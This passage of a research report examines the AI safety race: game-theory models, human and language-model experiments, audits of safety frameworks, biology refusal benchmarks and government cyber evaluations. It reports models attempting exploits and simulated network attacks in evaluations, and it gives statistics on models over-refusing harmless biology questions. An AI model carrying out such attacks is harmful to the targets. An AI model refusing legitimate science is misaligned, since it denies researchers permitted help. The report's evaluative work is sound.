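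Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes at which a developer goes ahead despite an expected loss. In the example it runs from 1.25 to 6.25, and doubling the loss extends it to 11.25. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear stand-off, where waiting keeps both sides alive, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent.

The *Saviour's Trap* arises when a developer thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. Suppose it gives its system an 80% chance of being safe and the rival's only 60%. Deploying first is still worth −2.6, but letting the rival go first is now worth −8, so the advantage of going first rises from 1.4 to 5.4. The additional 4 is the size of the loss multiplied by the perceived difference in safety. Because the loss no longer cancels out, a larger loss gives the developer a stronger reason to hurry. In this example, a perceived safety advantage of just over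 five percentage points would justify deploying a system that earned nothing.

A wide caution gap, or even a belief in one, can therefore push the more careful group to go faster. Tan argues that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI have all justified their companies' pace in roughly these terms, although at most one of them can lead the safest developer.

Deploying first does reduce the risk if a rival is certain to deploy and is less careful. It is a mistake if the developer overrates its own safety, if the rival would have waited, or if hurrying leaves the developer less time to make its system safe. Tan's model includes the last problem, since the chance of a safe system in it rises with the time spent on safety research.

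Much depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy anyway. Tan discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which restraint can last if the expected loss from a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first. He replies that their model covers the choice made before a race begins, while his covers a race already under way. But the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model are also already developing, and they can still slow down because each can react to the other. Whether a larger catastrophe deters developers therefore depends on whether one developer's restraint can change what another does.

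Tan also expects the winner to take nearly everything. This may fit a system powerful enough to dominate the world economy, but it does not fit today's models well, since developers several months behind the leaders still attract users. Sharing the prize weakens the incentive to go first. In the equal-safety example, the suicide region disappears if the second developer receives about 44% of the prize.

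### People play the race

These models calculate what players should do given certain aims. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people online, and 340 completed the experiment. Each played a company racing against one other participant and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round.

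| Your choice | Rival's choice | You earn | Rival earns | You advance | Rival advances |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Safe | Safe | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had advanced furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

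Suppose Ann and Ben are in the 60% group. In the first round, Ann plays Safe and Ben plays Unsafe. She earns 0.6 and advances one step, while he earns 2.4 and advances one and a half. If both play Safe for the next eight rounds, Ann finishes with 8.6. Ben wins by half a step and finishes with 110.4, but he has a 6.7% chance of losing it all, so his expected payoff is about 103. If he had also played Safe in the first round, each would have received 59. A single Unsafe move is therefore very tempting, and if Ben makes one, Ann has a strong reason to do the same.

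The incentives look different when players make the same choice in every round. The formulas of Fernández Domingos and Han give these expected earnings for one player:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | You Unsafe, rival Safe | You Safe, rival Unsafe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At 10%, two Unsafe players do slightly better than two Safe ones, so choosing Unsafe is hardly reckless. At 60% and 90%, a player does better by matching its rival, whether the rival always plays Safe or always plays Unsafe. This resembles the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a player's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

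The experiment did not confirm either of the main predictions the researchers had registered in advance. They expected people to be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but the average shares of Unsafe choices after the opening round were 56.4% and 55.8%. They also expected the size of the gambles people took in a separate task to be related, in either direction, to how often they chose Unsafe, but found no clear relationship.

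The 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time. The difference from each of the other groups was only just statistically significant. A figure caption in the paper gives the difference in the opposite direction, but the paper's table of averages is clear. About two-thirds of the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with less than a quarter of the 60% group, so the difference may partly reflect who took part. The difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for nationality, age, sex and risk preference.

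A rival's last move better predicted what players did. In one analysis of 2,888 decisions, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high after the rival had chosen Unsafe (95% confidence interval roughly 1.8 to 2.9). An increase of that size would raise a 45% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%.

The evidence that falling behind drives people to choose Unsafe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each additional step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but the confidence interval ran from almost nothing to 44%. The pattern disappeared after a player's own Unsafe move. The researchers also chose these analyses after seeing that their original predictions had failed. In the type of analysis they had registered, which let the overall rate of Unsafe play differ between pairs, neither the rival's last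 move nor the player's position was quite statistically significant.

People also played very differently from the researchers' simulated population, whose members tend to copy more successful strategies. With the main settings, the simulated population played Unsafe about 99% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and only 2% at 90%. The rate falls sharply at 90% because only a player who wins or ties can suffer a setback, which makes it worthwhile to stay half a step behind. The simulation came close to the real players only when the researchers made its members behave much more randomly.

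### Language models play the race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues gave the same game to seven language models and compared their first five rounds with those of 340 people. People chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. Each model played only 30 races, and several of the models were small, cheap versions.

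GPT-5.4-nano had almost the same average as people, at 54%, but it played differently. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns. All eleven occurred among people, while just over half of GPT-5.4-nano's sequences fitted none of them. Every sequence from Claude Opus 5 fitted one of two patterns.

The rival's last move best predicted what people and Claude Sonnet 5 would do next, while GPT-5-nano's choices were more closely related to its position in the race. Claude Opus 5 responded to the size of the risk much more strongly than people did, choosing Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%.

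When Pham and colleagues changed the instructions' description of the company's executive from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking, the models' share of Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points. In people, by contrast, willingness to gamble was almost unrelated to Unsafe play. A model's choices in this game are therefore weak evidence of any fixed attitude to risk and a poor substitute for the choices of human players.

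Caution did not fall steadily as the number of players rose, although *Racing to the Precipice* suggests it would. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 83% and 87%. But this is not a fair test of the theory, because there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and number of players, and the payoffs also changed with the number of players.

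It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers checked this most thoroughly with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. The seven may have done better, but a model can make a legal move without understanding its consequences.

### From players to laboratories

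The experiment with people suggests that players don't need an unusual appetite for risk to make Unsafe choices, and that they may copy a rival's carelessness. It cannot show that competition caused the Unsafe choices, because every participant had a rival. Testing that would require a comparison group that faced the same choices without a rival. The researchers could also have randomly assigned some players to start half a step behind, to test whether being behind changes what people do.

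The setback also differed from a catastrophe because it could hurt only the winner of the race. Many feared harms from AI would fall on rivals and on people who had no part in the decision. Participants might have been more careful if they could have hurt bystanders, or they might have given less weight to a loss they would share with everyone else.

Players knew the exact odds and which choice was Safe, whereas a developer has to estimate both the danger and how much a precaution would reduce it. The players were also strangers spending 20 minutes on a game for a few pounds. A laboratory's managers answer to investors, employees, customers and governments, and can negotiate with rivals or hire outside inspectors. The game leaves out all of these pressures, some of which favour speed and others caution.

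A laboratory that behaves like a player who is falling behind may have a different motive, just as Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 had several possible explanations. Written policies are more direct evidence of motive, because some developers have stated in advance that they may relax a safeguard if a competitor goes ahead without one.

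## What developers commit to on paper: audits of safety policies

Laws in California and the European Union now refer to frontier safety frameworks, but each company still writes its own. Comparing the promises in these frameworks is therefore a useful way to measure the caution gap. Two organisations have done this systematically, using quite different methods.

### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

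At a 2024 summit in Seoul, a group of AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the risk-management non-profit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of the twelve companies that had done so. Its standard comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have managed catastrophic risks for decades. The standard has 65 weighted criteria under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them and setting limits, treating them with security and safeguards, and governing the whole process.

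A criterion scores 0% if the company never mentions it and 100% if the company meets the highest standard, with five steps in between. "We will" scores higher than "we may consider". Two researchers assigned the first scores, two others checked them, and the team published its reasons for all 780.

| Company | Overall | Governance | Treating risks | Identifying risks | Analysing risks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
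| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
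| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| *Median* | 18% | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% |
| *Peer ceiling* | 54% | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% |

The caution gap compares models of similar capability, so the range from 34% to 8% overstates it by including Cohere and Naver, which were not among the leaders in capability. Scores run from 34% to 16% across the five companies that Stelling and colleagues counted as leaders (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). However, the audit leaves out six companies that had signed in Seoul but had published nothing, including Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Counting each of them as zero would lower the median from 18% to about 13.5%.

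Small differences in the ranking mean little. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI comes entirely from governance, and on the other three headings OpenAI averages 33% to Anthropic's 29%. Without governance, G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, would drop from third place to fifth. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, a conflict of interest that the researchers disclosed. The standard is also SaferAI's own. Siméon Campos, who worked on the audit, was the lead author of the paper that set it out.

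Stelling and colleagues also used the same weights to calculate the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion. They call this score the *peer ceiling*. It is 54%, three times the median.

The ceiling is far above even the best company's score because the companies' strengths rarely overlap. OpenAI scored 90% for its advisory committee on safety, where Anthropic scored 10%. Anthropic scored 75% for having a senior officer in charge of its policy, where OpenAI scored zero. G42 scored 90% for a management committee on AI risk, where nine of the other companies scored zero. Companies outside the five leaders earned 16 of the 65 best scores. Some of those scores may reflect promises that were easy to make, because a company with weaker models is less likely to have to keep them.

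The ceiling is 75% for governance, probably because companies can borrow committees and audits from banking or aviation. It is only 39% for risk analysis, which suggests that nobody has yet written down a good method. Even a company at the ceiling would lack some basic protections. None of the twelve promised to let outside testers publish their findings without interference, and none scored above 10% for looking for kinds of risk not already on its list.

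### Nine report cards

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers conduct and test results as well as written policy. The institute gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains, using public documents, safety benchmarks, press reports and a questionnaire to the companies. Seven outside experts gave letter grades. Each graded only the domains that matched their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades on the American scale, where a B is worth 3, a C 2 and a D 1.

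| Company | Overall | Winter 2025 | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
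| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | not graded | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The failing grades went to one company each from the United States, China and Europe, so country alone does not explain them. Meta rose from sixth place in the previous edition to fourth, after publishing a fuller framework and testing its models more. xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and one reviewer found "gaping holes" in its risk assessment. Some of the movement in rank may come from changes to the index, which added one reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use.

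Even the leaders shared weaknesses. No company had run a controlled trial of how far its flagship model helps people cause harm, and almost none had let an independent party review its safety tests. Only OpenAI disclosed how its external testing related to its internal use of a model, and it said the testing did not finish until after a period of broad internal use.

The index partly measures how willing companies are to share information. The five companies that answered the questionnaire took the first five places. xAI did not answer, for the first time since the first edition. Careful companies may be more likely to reply, but replying is also one of the 37 indicators, and companies that don't reply give reviewers less evidence to credit. The Future of Life Institute also admits that it cannot verify what companies tell it, or assess important measures that they rarely disclose, such as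 spending on the security of their model weights.

The institute also campaigns, which affects what it counts. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company that disagrees with the call may lose credit for its opinion rather than for carelessness. Because the institute keeps individual grades confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether a C means every reviewer gave a C or half gave a B and half a D.

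Both audits place Anthropic and OpenAI ahead and rate xAI the weakest of the five leading developers. But they are not independent of each other, because the institute's own reviewers graded safety frameworks using SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence. The audits also cover only companies, so they provide no evidence about universities or open collectives.

### One danger, four policies

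Hacking is a good subject for comparing developers' promises because Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 raised a similar danger at companies with very different policies. Unless another source is named, the wording below comes from the Future of Life Institute's comparison of the policies in force in June 2026.

OpenAI makes the most definite promise. Its April 2025 Preparedness Framework has two levels of dangerous capability. At the High level OpenAI requires tighter security and safeguards against misuse, and at the Critical level it commits to halting further development. A model reaches the Critical level for hacking, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance.

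In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for a coming model, Astra, and paused the Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was Critical and described stronger safeguards for releasing it. In practice, the pause set a condition for continuing the work and did not stop it entirely.

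Google DeepMind's policy sets one "critical capability level" for help with cyberattacks, with an alert threshold slightly below it to give early warning. If a model crosses the level, the company promises to add a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. The policy also links the level to a grade of security. But the reviewers could not tell which body inside the company could stop a release against its executives' wishes.

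Anthropic's best-known policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, contains no threshold for hacking and does not describe the two that Anthropic sets in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. One of those thresholds covers meaningful help with an attack, and the other covers fully autonomous operations. Each requires a particular argument that the model is safe, and Anthropic then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, given the likelihood and size of the harm.

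Z.ai has not published a safety framework. It has signed Chinese industry commitments to strengthen its assessment of misuse "in frontier fields" and to prevent misuse in high-risk scenarios, but these include no threshold and no consequence for crossing one. When Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August, it was not following any published rule of its own, so outsiders cannot predict whether it would delay another model.

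Even when policies include numbers, the one that looks stricter may not be. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's compliance framework sets a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But those figures match the definition of catastrophic risk in state law, and Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its main policy for far larger harms, such as threats to human existence.

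### Rules that depend on rivals

A *competitor-contingent clause* lets a developer relax a safeguard or a pause because of what rivals do. Auditors have found versions of it in the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to "train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection. Stelling and colleagues point to an exception to this commitment in the policy. If another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", on the grounds that it would be adding little to the danger. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

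In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed the company's promise to pause unilaterally and included an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, still has an appendix with that heading.

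The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI's 2025 framework leaves the company room to adjust its safeguard requirements in response to what competitors do. Stelling and colleagues report that version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company justify a deployment by how little risk it adds relative to competitors. Version 2.0 had no such term. Version 3.1 followed in April 2026, and by June one of the institute's reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had effectively voided its earlier commitments to pause.

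Meta builds the comparison with rivals into the threshold itself. Under its 2025 framework, a model crossed the threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, such as an automated attack on a well-defended company. The April 2026 version also counts a model as critical if its continued development could "substantially contribute" to such a scenario, but the test for deployment still includes "uniquely". Read literally, that test would allow a release if a rival's model already made the same attack possible, even if the rival guarded its model well. Anthropic's 2025 exception was narrower because it applied only when the rival lacked equivalent safeguards.

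Companies have also weakened promises without mentioning rivals. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places in its safety policy, dropped a commitment to external testing of its safeguards, and removed specific capability thresholds that had appeared in the draft. Grok 4, released that July, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking. xAI gave no clear justification for the changes, whereas Anthropic published its reasoning when it gave up its promise to pause alone. Without an explanation, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has learned something or lowered its standards.

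### Do the clauses drag standards down?

The argument for these clauses is strongest when a danger is already public, because one company's restraint then protects few people. The clauses also limit how much a developer loses by acting alone. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued that fixed thresholds could put a developer at a disadvantage if competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. Caution can also take a lot of computing power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm loses by slowing down alone. Such a firm would probably break an unconditional promise to pause, so a conditional promise may be more honest.

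Anthropic (2026) also said that version 3.0 was meant to keep what had worked and make the company's decisions more transparent and accountable. The company now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. One goal was to build an internal method for finding ways past its chemical and biological weapons filters that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of everyone in its public bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it reached this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. A dated goal like this is easier to check than a promise to keep risks "below acceptable levels", although Anthropic itself judged whether it had succeeded.

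The reviewers object that such clauses let one company's lapse lower the standard for all of them, because each company measures itself against the others. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Suppose every developer may release a model that adds up to 10% to the danger already on the market. If nine releases in a row each added the full 10%, the danger would more than double without anyone breaking the rule.

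Under a clause like the one in version 2.2 of Anthropic's safety policy, the company that wants to relax a safeguard also decides whether its rival's safeguards are good enough. It could then use its low opinion of a competitor to justify relaxing its own protections. Companies can disagree about whether safeguards are adequate, as Anthropic's researchers and Z.ai did about those on GLM-5.3.

Tying a company's rules to what its rivals do need not lower standards, however. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can sustain a slower pace because each responds to the other. But the clauses that Stelling and colleagues quote let a company loosen its rules when others are lax but do not commit it to tighten them when others are strict. Public statements in 2026 came closest to such a commitment. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and the head of Google DeepMind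 said that he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, all three made this conditional on well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms that everyone could verify.

Anthropic hopes to raise standards by example instead, which it calls a "race to the top". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi quotes Dario Amodei as saying that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. The blogger accepts that this happens but objects that Anthropic's pursuit of the most powerful models also encourages others to race. SaferAI's figures suggest that there had been little imitation by 2025. If companies had readily copied one another's best commitments,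 the median would have been much closer to the peer ceiling.

### Promises and conduct

Some developers have done less than they promised, and others have done more. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests, although it had promised to share its results. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 without having promised anything.

Anthropic's conduct in November 2026 is harder to classify. Nine months after dropping its promise to pause alone, it slowed down without waiting for a general agreement. It postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* adds that the company will wait 14 days after training each such model before using it for research on its successors. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the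 delay in training. The slowdown came less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as calling the delays "costly".

Anthropic's delay suggests that a weaker written policy doesn't necessarily mean less cautious conduct. It doesn't fully replace the old promise, though, because Anthropic chose the delay's timing and length and can end it at any time. A written rule might make the next delay more predictable. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company plans to have a policy on the pace of development by that date.

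Policies also change faster than auditors can grade them. SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and the Future of Life Institute graded version 3.2, but by July the company was on version 3.4. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its framework. Much of that framework dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

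Stelling and colleagues checked whether a company describes a process, not whether the process works. A company could therefore score well and keep its promises without protecting anyone. For example, its threshold could be clear but too high to catch a dangerous model in time, or a determined user could remove its safeguards in an afternoon. Finding such failures requires testing the models themselves.

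## How models from different developers compare: safeguards, time lags and the effect of withholding

xAI ranked last among the five leading developers in both audits of written policy. Yet its Grok 4.20 refused 80% of the dangerous biology questions that researchers asked it in May 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro both refused fewer, although their developers have stronger written policies.

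### The same biology questions for 52 models

In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation in Massachusetts, gave the same 542 prompts to 52 models from ten developers. They wanted to measure how often models answer dangerous questions and how often they refuse harmless ones.

Fifteen specialists wrote the prompts by hand and checked them in three rounds of review. They wrote 249 about knowledge that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as how to obtain live high-risk pathogens, and think models should refuse to answer these for anyone. Another 149 concern research that has legitimate uses but notable potential for misuse. Marshall and colleagues would let models answer these for verified scientists but not for the general public. The last 144 cover harmless biology, and models should always answer them.

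Each model received each prompt ten times, with no attempt to trick it. Unless the developer's service blocked the request, three small language models voted on whether the reply contained what the user had asked for. A full answer with a warning counted as an answer, and a vague reply counted as a refusal. The three small models agreed about 96% of the time.

For some of the models, the table gives the share of the 398 dangerous prompts that each refused. Marshall and colleagues retested four leading closed models on 2 July.

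| Model | Developer | Weights | Refused, first run | Refused, July |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | closed | 96.4% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | closed | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | xAI | closed | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | closed | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| gpt-oss 120B | OpenAI | open | 47.1% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | closed | 45.5% | 73.5% |
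| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | closed | 41.1% | – |
| GLM 5.2 | Z.ai | open | 33.4% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | closed | 28.1% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek | open | 5.6% | – |

Every open-weight model refused less than half of the dangerous prompts, and these rates are a best case because users can train the refusals away. But openness explains only part of the variation between models. Google's closed Gemini 2.5 models refused roughly 9% to 12%, and OpenAI's closed GPT-4 generation refused 11% to 26%. Newer models from both companies refuse far more, so some of the difference between developers comes from when they built their models.

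Anthropic's models score from 28% to 96%, a range nearly as wide as the whole field's. Marshall and colleagues attribute this to the company reserving its strongest protections for its most capable models. A low score is therefore proof of carelessness only if the model is capable enough for its answers to matter.

The July results show that a closed model's safeguards can change within weeks. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 28 percentage points, while GPT-5.5 lost 15 and Grok 4.20 lost 12. Almost all of Gemini's refusals in July came from the service around the model, up from none in May. Z.ai could not make such a change for people who had already downloaded GLM 5.2.

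### Harmless questions and shared mistakes

Most of the 52 models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. The exceptions were mainly the strictest models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76% and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 79%, while Anthropic's other heavily guarded models answered between 86% and 89%.

Marshall and colleagues found that these mistaken refusals clustered in subjects close to the dangerous ones. The specialists had deliberately placed 60 of the 144 harmless prompts in those subjects, including one that asks how to tell antibodies produced by a vaccine from those produced by an infection. If all of Sonnet 4.6's mistaken refusals fell among those 60, it refused more than half of them. A virologist or public health student would probably notice these refusals, though a cancer researcher might never see one.

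When Gemini 3.1 Pro began refusing many more dangerous prompts, its rate of answering harmless ones changed by no more than about two percentage points. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reasonably concludes that a developer can improve safety without blocking ordinary science.

A user refused by one model can ask another. In July, about 60% of the dangerous prompts got an answer from at least one of the four leading closed models, while GPT-5.5, the most permissive of them, answered about 48%. If the four had made their mistakes independently, the formula for unequal groups would give a combined figure of about 75%. The comparison is rough because the 60% was scored slightly differently, but it suggests that the models let through many of the same prompts. Claude Opus 4.8 added nothing to the combined 60%. Only ten of the 398 dangerous prompts went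 unanswered by all 52 models, and DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379.

Nearly every developer missed one dangerous theme, which Marshall and colleagues do not identify. Most of the models answered every prompt about it, and it accounted for more than 40% of the mistakes made by each of the four strictest. Marshall and colleagues favour a common minimum standard but warn that uniform safeguards could create more blind spots like this one.

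BioTIER measures whether a model answers, not whether the answer is right or would help anyone do harm. Marshall and colleagues cite a randomised trial, using models from mid-2025, in which AI assistance gave novices no statistically significant overall advantage in laboratory work relevant to virology. But so many people in both groups failed to finish that the trial could have missed a real effect. BioTIER may also make some models look more cautious than they are, because it used single prompts in English and did not test whether models kept refusing when a user persisted. Several AI companies helped fund its development, although Marshall and colleagues report that funders did not help write the prompts or analyse the results.

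### When companies and governments test other people's models

OpenAI and Anthropic tried a more direct comparison in early summer 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. They published the results that August. With some outer safeguards switched off, Anthropic judged OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well behaved overall as its own models. It also found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than expected to help simulated users with harmful plans. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models declined less often but made more errors.

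BioTIER partly supports this, since o3 refused 73% of the dangerous prompts and the GPT-4 generation refused no more than about a quarter. But it also found that Claude Opus 4 refused just over 90%, well above o3. BioTIER left the outer safeguards on, which may account for the difference. A ranking of models can therefore differ from a ranking of the products people use.

Governments have mostly compared models from different countries. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does this work. According to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*, CAISI's 2025 evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, and the American models solved over 20% more of the software and cybersecurity tasks. CAISI also reported security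 weaknesses in DeepSeek's models. In NIST's announcement, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the report was clear that "American AI dominates". The measurements may still be accurate, but the US government wants to sell American AI, so it is not a neutral judge.

In July 2026, CAISI and its British counterpart, AISI, jointly tested Kimi K3 shortly before the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the model's weights. CAISI (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop attacks on software or from attacking a simulated company network.

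Kimi K3 did much worse than its American rivals on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM 5.2 scored 24%, while The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives an average of 76% for the leading US models. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choosing on the target, while the leading US models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

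In the simulated network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. CAISI and AISI took this as a sign that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own once someone gave it access. But the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

The test is good evidence that Kimi K3's safeguards were weak. It does not measure how much better the US models' safeguards would have held up, because CAISI and AISI had switched them off to measure the models' full ability.

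### How far behind the open models are

The capability lag is the time it takes for another group's model to do what a leading model can already do. Estimates for open-weight models range from about three to eight months, partly because the organisations producing the estimates measure different things.

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, its Capabilities Index, and works out how long ago the best closed models reached the level of the best open ones. In October 2025 it put the average lag at three months. By May 2026 its estimate for the period since January was four months, with an average gap of 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Both lags are shorter than the 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, that *Beyond the Binary* quotes from a 2024 Epoch report.

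CAISI estimates a longer lag than Epoch's four months. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the leading US models overall. The choice of benchmarks may explain much of the difference. An online analysis, *How far behind are open models*, compared results on public and private benchmarks and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Developers can tune a model to a public benchmark more easily than to one they have never seen. If Epoch's figure were understated by that factor, the corrected lag would be close to CAISI's. The same analysis notes that private benchmarks may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often reach Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and poor hosting can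 lower a model's score.

For hacking, the figure of four to seven months comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), which used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded beginner could solve to ones that need more than ten years' experience. GLM 5.2, released in June, did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both about four months older. The second was a set of simulated networks, including the one that Kimi K3 later attacked, where a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM 5.2 got only as far on these as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

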